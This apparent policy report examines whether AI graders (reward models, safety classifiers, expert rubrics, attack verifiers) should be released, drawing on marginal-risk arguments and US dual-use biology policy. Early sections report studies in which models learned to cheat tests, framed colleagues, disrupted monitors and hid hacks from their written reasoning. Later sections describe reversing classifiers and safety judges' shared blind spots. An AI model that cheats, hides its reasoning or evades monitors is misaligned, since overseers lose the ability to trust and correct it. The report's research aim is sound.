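| Source of knowledge about cheats | Model | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 4.0–4.3% | 18% | 1–2% |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
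| Instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% | 4–10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B (two runs) | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% | 9–15% |

The overall rate works out as the average of six tests, and most of it comes from one, so the failure is narrower than the phrase "emergent misalignment" suggests. In the run that reached 12.8%, the rates on the six tests add up to 77 percentage points, and framing a colleague accounts for 65 of them.

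Some of the misalignment also had other causes. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. Among the models trained on documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had become more misaligned too. Training on the documents alone, before any reward, raised the overall rate of misalignment in two of the four models, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own models. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became less misaligned.

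The researchers found that the original grading of the misalignment tests could mark gibberish, confusion or a misread question as misaligned, and they corrected it before using it. They suspect that larger models, or cheats that are harder to memorise, might produce a stronger effect. So far, the open replication supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's: training a model against a test it can fool sometimes makes it behave worse elsewhere, by an amount that varies greatly between models.

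One new result involved a drift penalty, a standard safeguard against reward hacking. Olmo 32B still learned to cheat when trained with the penalty, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, which made the cheating harder to see. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the cheat and showed more misalignment on the other tests.

### A penalty on the wrong text at Google

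Google produced a similar concealment by mistake. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty on shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

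According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all answers, so they understate the change. If hacks rose in line with the 26% figure, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising fourfold, from about 11 to 46, and open ones falling only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had improved a lot.

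Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the misdirected penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. However, the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the 26% figure counts typical signs of hacking, some of which may not be real hacks. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

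### Which cases bear on release

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases, a developer was training its own model with its own grader, so keeping the grader from outsiders would have made no difference. These problems are matters for a developer's own quality checks. OpenAI needed a way to stop the run, or a quick check beforehand that the reward ranked a cheerful sentence above an offensive one. The cheating on coding tasks calls for better tests, and Google had to keep a penalty from applying to text it wasn't meant for.

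Anthropic kept its environments and weights private, and Golechha and colleagues describe their lack of access as a "blocker" for further work on why cheating spreads. They published their own code, environments and some of their trained models so that others could continue that work.

The OpenAI accident is somewhat relevant to release decisions because it shows that reversing an ordinary reward model can produce fluent and thoroughly unwanted text. The paper that disclosed the accident was accompanied by training code, smaller trained models and some of the human labels. Releasing these was reasonable when the risk was explicit text from GPT-2, but the decision would be harder if the labels had been rankings of something more dangerous.

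The drug discovery and text-steering cases are closer to what a release control is meant to prevent, but they too are demonstrations by people using their own tools. None of the cases here involves an outsider who obtained a released grader and did harm with it. The drug discovery experiment is the most relevant, because the toxicity predictor identified which molecules were likely to be dangerous, and reversing it directed the generator towards them. Steering text towards abuse adds much less. Even for the toxicity predictor, von Csefalvay argues that a determined adversary has long been able to get the necessary data and tools, in which case restricting one company's software would provide very little protection.

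## What a released grader adds to what is already available

Von Csefalvay objected to restricting a toxicity predictor on the grounds that a determined adversary could get the same thing elsewhere. This argument about marginal risk is convincing for most text graders, but less so for graders that contain knowledge few people have and for programs that check whether an attack works.

### How to measure marginal risk

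*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of models with downloadable weights. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the release and the defences already in place. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that the release adds risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and list the uncertainties and assumptions.

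Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They also worked through two examples of their own. They rated the marginal risk of open models for finding software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They rated the marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and people had already been harmed. The vulnerability rating dates from February 2024, and models have become far better at finding vulnerabilities since then, so it is not a reliable guide to the current risk.

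The method applies to graders with little change, but the people who benefit may be different. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and adapting the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Many good graders, however, are small enough to run on a single graphics card. A misuser still needs a model to train and the skill to train it, which rules out most amateurs, while a state laboratory could build nearly any grader itself. A release therefore probably matters most to people who can train a model but could not build a comparable grader.

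Critics have focused on the baseline against which marginal risk is measured. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. If the baseline includes existing models, every new model can look safe while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level. Suppose five developers have each released an equivalent grader. Withdrawing any one of them would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of about zero, even though together they supply the whole capability.

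GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A competitor's model is hard to evaluate accurately, so a company may relax its safeguards by mistake. Small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues more bluntly that a developer can get a large increase in risk past a test of marginal risk by dividing it into small steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total is 10%. The post compares this reasoning to that of a laboratory that excuses its poor biosecurity by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless.

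OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judges the marginal risk of the company's gpt-oss models to be small, but adds that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if no single release adds much risk.

These are good arguments against treating low marginal risk as permission to release anything. They are weaker as arguments that a restriction would protect anyone. If an equally good grader is free to download, withholding another achieves very little, however high the total risk is. The criticism matters most for the first grader of its kind, since its release sets the baseline for later ones.

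Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't settle a release decision alone. It doesn't account for the benefits of releasing a model, the downsides of keeping it closed, or risks that nobody has thought of.

### Substitutes for a released grader

Someone who can't get a particular grader can prompt a general model to judge instead. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how good this substitute has become. The researchers tested judges on RewardBench 2, where the grader must usually pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. With ordinary instructions, the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.3%. The researchers then had a model write several sets of guidance on how to compare answers, using 100 labelled cases from each subject area, and kept the set that worked best. With that guidance in its prompt and no change to its parameters,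 the same judge scored 86.8%.

That figure leaves out one of the benchmark's six areas, which tests how graders handle several equally correct answers. On the other five, Liu and colleagues' best standard Skywork model averages 84.7% and an experimental version averages 87.1%, based on the scores they report. The test cases differ slightly because Yue and colleagues excluded those they had used to write the guidance. Still, a prompted judge now performs about as well as the best specialised reward models of mid-2025.

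Poor guidance can make a judge less accurate. When the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric for each question, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6%, whereas guidance developed from labelled cases raised it to 70.5%. Guidance written for one judge also helped other judges, so a developer who withholds a judge's weights but publishes its instructions may still release much of what makes it useful. Developing such guidance for a hazardous subject, though, would still require someone to label the 100 cases correctly.

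The second option is to download a different reward model. *RewardBench 2* reports that a reward model used for reinforcement learning should come from the same model family as the model being trained, or the results can be much worse, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a grader will be useful to everyone. This restriction is mild in practice, since the Skywork series alone includes versions built on both Llama and Qwen, two of the most widely used open families.

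The misuser can also train directly on examples, without a grader. *RewardBench 2* notes that methods that learn directly from preference pairs reportedly work better than a separate reward model in many cases. Removing a model's refusals can be even simpler. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report on open weights, cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its performance. Someone who only wants a model that stops refusing therefore has little reason to reverse a safety classifier.

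Examples are a poor substitute when the misuser has none worth copying, which is where a grader is most valuable.

### General preference reward models

Open reward models for general quality are plentiful and accurate. The table gives scores on three public tests. RM-Bench measures whether a grader can score answers on substance despite differences in style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions with objectively right or wrong answers. The scores come from Liu and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* and, for the 32-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA (2025).

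| Grader | Access | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | Open weights | 68.3% | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | Open weights | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (experimental) | Open weights | 86.5% | 96.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron GenRM-Principle, 32B | Open weights | – | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Paid service | 79.5% | – | – |
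| Claude Opus 4 as judge | Paid service | 76.5% | – | – |
| o3-mini (high) as judge | Paid service | – | – | 86.2% |

The closed models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. But companies have also kept releasing stronger graders. NVIDIA used a 235-billion-parameter grader to train its Nemotron 3 Super model and released the grader in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603*, 2026). In June it released another with 550 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2026). A small developer can now download a grader that NVIDIA used to train one of its main models.

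Building a grader from scratch takes a lot of labour. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40,476 comparisons for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* and kept three judgements for each, or about 121,000 in all. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software. A newcomer can skip nearly all of this work, because the dataset is free to use, even commercially.

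Liu and colleagues found that the quality of such data matters more than its volume. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of their selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test, filtering new data with language models alone improved the grader by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Human judgement was the expensive part, and much of it is now in public datasets and the weights of released graders.

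A misuser gains little by reversing one of these models, and even less if it was trained on NVIDIA's data. Wang and colleagues removed prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content before anyone compared the answers, so a reward model trained only on those comparisons has learned very little about how dangerous answers differ from harmless ones. Controls on this class of model would therefore protect almost nobody while burdening many legitimate users.

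### Content-safety classifiers

Safety classifiers score how hazardous content is, so reversing them works better, but they are nearly as easy to get. Besides Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, an open classifier from academic and non-profit researchers. Prompted judges are also catching up on safety. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which test whether a grader can tell when a model should refuse, the guidance developed by Yue and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B from 69.6% to 93.3%, compared with 96.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

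Using a commercial classifier as a reward is also cheap. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to be safer, using scores from Jev, a paid service that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Each run produced 76,800 answers and cost between $1.60 and $2.20 in Jev fees. Someone who reversed the sign of the reward to train a harmful model would pay the same fees, if the provider didn't notice.

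For this money, the misuser mostly gets a model that produces abuse or complies with harmful requests. Ordinary training on examples can already create such a model cheaply.

A classifier trained on a narrow and dangerous subject deserves more caution, particularly if it learned to separate serious technical help from vague talk. The risk of evasion can also justify keeping a classifier private, even when reversing it would be useless. If the classifier protects a live service, someone with its weights can privately test different wordings until one gets through.

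### Graders with scarce expert knowledge

A grader for a hazardous biology test may be an answer key, a rubric written by specialists, or a model trained on their judgements. None of these has to be reversed, and a reader can learn from the answer key without training a model.

How much such a grader adds depends on the knowledge already available in open models, which was substantial by August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on the practical, often unwritten knowledge needed to troubleshoot biological work. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A model that can answer such questions almost as well as an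 expert can probably also mark other models' answers reasonably well, although the test did not measure marking.

Expertise may still be scarce. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes most of its evaluations as harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps, and says that specialists must carefully select the training data for advanced capabilities. Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hired human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models. The companies presumably would not have paid for this if a model could have done the work as well.

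The main difficulty in building an expert grader is therefore getting experts to label the cases. The 100 labelled cases that sufficed for Yue and colleagues would cost little to produce in everyday subjects, but a misuser without training in virology can't produce even 100 reliable labels about virology and would find it much easier to steal or download them.

The harm also depends on physical obstacles. NTIA noted in 2024 that information may not be the greatest obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon, since making one also requires obtaining materials and producing the agent with suitable equipment. Its statement that no model at the time offered more help than the internet is now too old to rely on, but the physical obstacles remain. They reduce the risk from a leaked answer key but don't remove it, because practical troubleshooting is the kind of help a person in a laboratory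 would want.

So the marginal risk of these graders is high compared with the other classes, though it is probably falling. A developer could estimate it by having the best open judge and the proposed grader score the same hazardous answers, then comparing both sets of scores with those of experts. The difference in accuracy between the two is roughly what a release would add.

### Verifiers of working cyberattacks

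Programs that check whether an attack works don't need reversing either, and the simplest ones have been free for years. Kapoor and colleagues mention fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watch for crashes, and Metasploit, a free collection of tools for testing known attacks. An attacker can check one attack on one public program by installing the program and trying the attack on it.

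Training a model takes many such checks on many different targets. Someone has to install vulnerable software, isolate each copy, decide what counts as success and reset everything after each attempt. NTIA suggests that groups that attack often enough will have rich training data and places to experiment. A large, well-organized collection of targets would help less experienced groups more, because it would save them most of that preparation.

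An LLM judge is an imperfect replacement for such a verifier. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on a related problem, deciding whether a model operating a computer had completed its task. Training commonly requires a grader with about 90% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 89.7%. The largest open models were within four points of it, and the smallest were about twenty points behind it.

A few percentage points of accuracy matter when success is rare. Suppose ten of every 100 attempted attacks work, and a judge classifies both successes and failures correctly 90% of the time. It will pass nine working attacks and nine of the 90 that failed, so half of what it passes is useless. At 86% accuracy, about 59% is useless. A released verifier that actually runs the attack can bring that share close to zero, provided the model can't fool it, which is a substantial gain over a prompted judge.

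Defenders benefit from the same accuracy, because they can use a verifier to confirm that a reported flaw is real and to check that a patch has closed it. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that automated detection favours defenders as long as they have better access to the systems and invest in using the tools. Whether this holds for a particular verifier depends largely on its targets. A verifier built on old, patched flaws mostly supports research and training, while one that targets unpatched software in wide use gives attackers something they can use immediately.

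### What developers release and withhold

Current practice roughly follows these differences, although safety is only one of the reasons. Companies publish general reward models freely. Wang and colleagues say they released their data because the research community needs good comparisons that businesses can also use. They relied on human annotators partly because OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. Such licence terms already restrict some grading data for reasons unrelated to misuse.

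Meta, Google and OpenAI published the weights of their safety classifiers, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard, so that other developers could screen their own products. Anthropic has not released its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for help with weapons, including biological and chemical ones. The Jev classifier is available only as a paid service.

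How much of an expert test is released varies with its subject. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, together with the rubrics that physicians wrote for it. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and its makers have not published the full set of questions and answers. Both contain costly expert knowledge, so scarcity alone can't explain the difference. The rubrics in a medical test like HealthBench are useful mainly to people who want to give good medical advice.

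Researchers who study graders also withhold details. Lee and colleagues published only aggregate results about where safety judges fail, plus two shortened examples with names and drug doses masked, because precise details of the failures could help people evade the judges.

### What open graders make possible

The same study is a good example of what outside testing can find. Lee and colleagues looked for *confident misses*, harmful answers that a judge confidently rates as safe. These are dangerous because many systems send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, so confident misses don't get a second check.

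On a public test set with 267 harmful answers, Jev confidently passed 30, or 11.2%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open classifiers set to refer the same share of cases to a stronger judge, confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4%. More worryingly, both passed many of the same answers as Jev. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 should have passed about three of Jev's 30, but it passed 15, and WildGuard passed 16.

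Stronger judges did not solve the problem. In a later audit of answers from models trained against Jev, people labelled as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. An operator who adds a second judge to check the first may therefore get much less protection than the judges' separate accuracy figures suggest.

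The audit was small, and its two human annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They never both called the same confident miss harmful. Some of the shared blind spot may therefore be disagreement about what counts as harm. The overlap on the larger public test set is better evidence.

This finding supports outside access more clearly than it supports open weights. The researchers needed only Jev's paid service to find its confident misses. But Jev's version changed during the project, so they had to repeat their checks. A downloaded classifier stays the same, so another team can run the same test years later and know that any difference comes from its own work.

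Open weights also allow audits that a scoring service would make difficult. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models from five developers. Researchers can trace a bias to pretraining only if they know which base model each grader came from, and providers of closed graders needn't disclose that. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares five open reward models and warns against relying on the standard benchmarks to detect social bias.

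A grader trained on questions from those benchmarks can score well without being any good, and outsiders can't check for this unless the training data is open. According to the same paper, the developers of an earlier Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with questions in the original RewardBench.

Small developers get the most practical benefit. They can't hire 6,400 annotators, and some can't send private conversations to another company for screening. Tse and colleagues add that open weights help people adapt models to languages and specialised work that large companies neglect. Even an imperfect open classifier can be useful in training. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard's scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of harmful requests on one standard test fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in another. On a second test,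 the trained model gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so a developer would still need to check the result with other graders.

Openness can also spread mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on the original RewardBench were based directly or indirectly on the same model or used very similar training data. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a widely used open model can cause failures across many products at once, and that its developer can't force anyone to install a correction. This is a reason for more variety among open graders, which restricting their release would probably reduce.

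The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and an individual grader may differ from the rest of its class.

| Class of grader | Usefulness when reversed | Scarcity | Benefit of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference reward models | Low. Reversal mostly produces poor answers. | Very low. Accurate models and large datasets are free. | High. Outsiders can audit them, and small developers avoid the cost of labelling. |
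| Content-safety classifiers | Low to moderate. Reversal encourages abuse and compliance that cheaper methods also produce. | Low for broad classifiers, higher for ones specialised in weapons. | High. Small developers can screen their products, and outsiders can find shared failures. |
| Graders with scarce expert knowledge | High without reversal. The ordinary score favours correct hazardous answers. | High in some subjects, but probably falling as open models improve. | Moderate. Openness helps researchers reproduce tests, but most of them don't need hazardous answer keys. |
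| Verifiers of working cyberattacks | High without reversal. The ordinary score favours attacks that work. | Low for single known flaws, higher for large collections of prepared targets. | High for defenders, who can confirm flaws and test patches, but lower when the targets remain unpatched. |

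## How DURC policy decided what to control

If only a few graders are risky enough to justify a release control, officials need a rule that identifies them without requiring a review of the rest. The US government has been trying to write such a rule for biology since 2004. Most life sciences research is harmless, and in successive policies officials have tried to identify the exceptions by naming dangerous organisms, describing dangerous results, or both.

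### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

Early US controls applied to materials. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register if they held "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. These laws did little to control what laboratories could publish. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, found that no national or international body was responsible for weighing an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before it began.

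The committee proposed reviewing seven "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, more virulent or more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee defined the experiments by their results and did not limit them to a list of organisms. It considered only microbes and their products, which it saw as the most imminent threat, and expected the list of experiments would have to expand.

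The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006) contains an early version of the definition that later policies adapted. This early version covers research reasonably anticipated to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment, among other things. The draft also rearranged the seven experiments and added two results: making a population more susceptible to an agent, and creating a novel pathogen or reviving an extinct one.

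*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) introduced a list of 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza. Officials chose them because they posed a risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Funding agencies first had to find projects that involved a listed agent and one of seven effects, which were similar to those in the NSABB draft. They then had to decide which of those projects met the definition of DURC, which now required "a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

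A second policy, in September 2014, applied the same scope to the institutions doing the research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked whether the scope should be wider. Its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that 11 of 18 comments favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured expansion. One respondent suggested dropping the list of 15 agents and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. The list was partly an administrative convenience, and OSTP planned to reconsider it after some experience.

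### The 2014 funding pause and P3CO

The list of 15 omitted the SARS and MERS viruses, and this limit showed within weeks. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route.

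"Gain of function" needed a narrow definition because a policy against it in general would have covered a large part of biology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such changes often occur naturally, and researchers also induce them to study how viruses evolve and to develop vaccines.

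The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a review framework called P3CO, based on White House guidance issued that January. It applied to pathogens that an experiment had made more transmissible or virulent, and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Natural pathogens were not covered, however dangerous they were. For several years, the US ran this rule, which was based on a pathogen's properties and had no list of organisms, alongside a rule with a list.

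### The three-part filter of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two rules. Its Category 1 replaced the DURC policies and covered only research that met three tests.

The first was a listed agent. The policy replaced the 15 agents with all the select agents (68 in August 2024) and most other pathogens that require high-containment laboratories. The second was one of nine listed outcomes, which were mostly the earlier effects divided more finely. The research had to produce one of these outcomes or be "reasonably anticipated" to do so, meaning that relevant experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The experts didn't have to be confident that the outcome would occur, but one that was technically possible and highly unlikely did not count.

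For the third test, reviewers had to judge whether the research could reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. The quoted phrase replaced "directly", and the threat no longer had to have "broad" consequences.

Suppose a team tests an existing vaccine against a listed virus without changing the virus. The work has none of the nine outcomes, so it is outside Category 1 and nobody has to debate how a terrorist might use it. Researchers can make the first two checks fairly quickly, which leaves the difficult judgement for a small number of projects.

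Category 2 replaced P3CO. It covered work expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or an extinct pathogen with pandemic potential. It had no list of organisms, so it applied whatever organism the researchers started from.

The third test worried the people who would have to apply it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant said "minor modification" could be read very broadly, and a conscientious scientist doing basic research might conclude that bioterrorists could use the work. Another suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use, since words like "potentially" and "highly likely" mean different things to different people. The participants were invited, and they were predicting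 how the policy would work because it had not yet taken effect. Their predictions were never fully tested, because a presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement policy.

### The shift from lists to risk in 2026

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from July 2026 and describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It covers any biological agent capable of causing disease or other harm, including biologically derived toxins. The agent list is gone, and the seven outcomes are close to those of 2012:

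- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- creating resistance to treatment or prevention, or helping the agent evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

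The research must meet the outcome criterion and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that impairs the health system or a serious loss to agriculture.

The policy then divides research by how likely the outcome is. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which seeks one of the outcomes, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of achieving it. They may fund potential DGOF research, which "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes, only after an independent body, the ITPRB, has reviewed it to ensure that it is not DGOF.

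The border between the two is unclear. The policy does not define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but the definition of potential DGOF uses a slightly different phrase. If the same threshold applies to that phrase, an outcome counts only if experts expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Otherwise, almost any imaginable outcome might count.

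| Rule | Organisms covered | Results covered | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Microbes and their products | Seven experiments | Potential for misuse |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven effects | Direct misuse with broad consequences |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Greater harm, or greater spread by the respiratory route, in mammals | No separate test |
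| P3CO, 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Pandemic potential |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Select agents and most other high-containment pathogens | Nine outcomes | Significant threat after little or no modification |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential | Four outcomes or actions | Significant threat to health systems or security |
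| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Seven outcomes | Significant negative societal consequences |

The argument for abandoning lists is that they cover only dangers somebody has already recognised. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) add that modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms, so an organism's name is a weaker guide to the danger than it once was. They also warn that a list can give false security and make people less watchful for new risks. But they accept that lists create clear boundaries and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

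Without a list of agents, institutions must exercise judgement much more often. A workshop participant quoted by Gillum and colleagues feared that the outcome "alter the host range" would cover everyday work on *E. coli*. The agent list in the 2024 policy would have excluded most of that work. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal funds must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions, and ordinary *E. coli* experiments fall outside them only because they are unlikely to have serious consequences for society. Excluding these experiments is probably right, but someone at each institution has to make that judgement.

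### Computer models

Computational work has stayed outside the mandatory rules. The 2012 policy counted modelling and bioinformatics as life sciences, but it covered a project only if it involved a listed agent. When OSTP consulted on the institutional policy, it asked whether to include computer experiments on the biology of the 15 agents. Two commenters supported including them, and two others asked for more guidance if that went ahead. The final policy applied only to research that directly involved the agents.

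The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. It suggested that they weigh the benefits and risks and plan how to share results and datasets. This oversight was voluntary, but the policy recommended it regardless of who funded the work. The policy also mentioned artificial intelligence.

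The 2026 policy applies when researchers propose to make or modify an actual organism based on a computer design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even software that designs novel biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person the US government identified as a risk. The policy no longer encourages voluntary oversight. Instead, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls this group an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop anything.

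Both DGOF categories in the current successor to DURC policy cover only research "with a biological agent". A grader that scores how virulent a virus is likely to be is software, so a federally funded team could apparently train and publish one without any review under the policy.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* asks Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. The center considers the current risks low but expects them to rise as AI improves. It wants narrow rules aimed at pathogens that could cause mass casualties worldwide, and it proposes deciding whether some biological datasets should be available only through managed access.

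Pannu and colleagues, several of them at the same center, add that biological AI models aim to do on a computer what researchers now do in a laboratory, so a rule tied to laboratory work covers less as the models improve. The private sector is a second gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the sector may account for about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, though nobody knows how much of that would meet the DURC tests.

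There are also good arguments against extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone still has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design, which may not be viable. That makes physical synthesis an attractive place for controls. A White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen orders and customers. Opponents of wider oversight also argue that it would raise costs, discourage innovation and drive research to countries with looser rules. Pannu and colleagues, who support evaluating high-risk models, agree that testing every model for every possible biological misuse would be infeasible. But they note that screening can't stop someone who takes a published design to a country where suppliers don't screen.

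The objection about viability is more convincing for models that propose designs than for graders. An accurate grader could help someone seeking to cause harm pick out the few designs that work, though it would not replace laboratory work.

### A scope filter for graders

The 2024 filter is the better template for grader controls because it was written to catch knowledge that others could misapply. The 2026 outcomes concern changes to organisms and their hosts, and include information only as one possible kind of harmful consequence. The 2024 wording also covers "knowledge, information, products, or technologies", so a version for graders would include rubrics, answer keys and labelled data as well as model weights.

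A short list of hazards could replace the agent list. Listing particular graders would be useless, since a developer can retrain one and release it under another name. The 2012 criterion, potential for mass casualties or devastating damage to the economy or critical infrastructure, would suit a list of hazards well. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks on important systems would clearly qualify. Hate speech and bad medical advice do harm but would not qualify.

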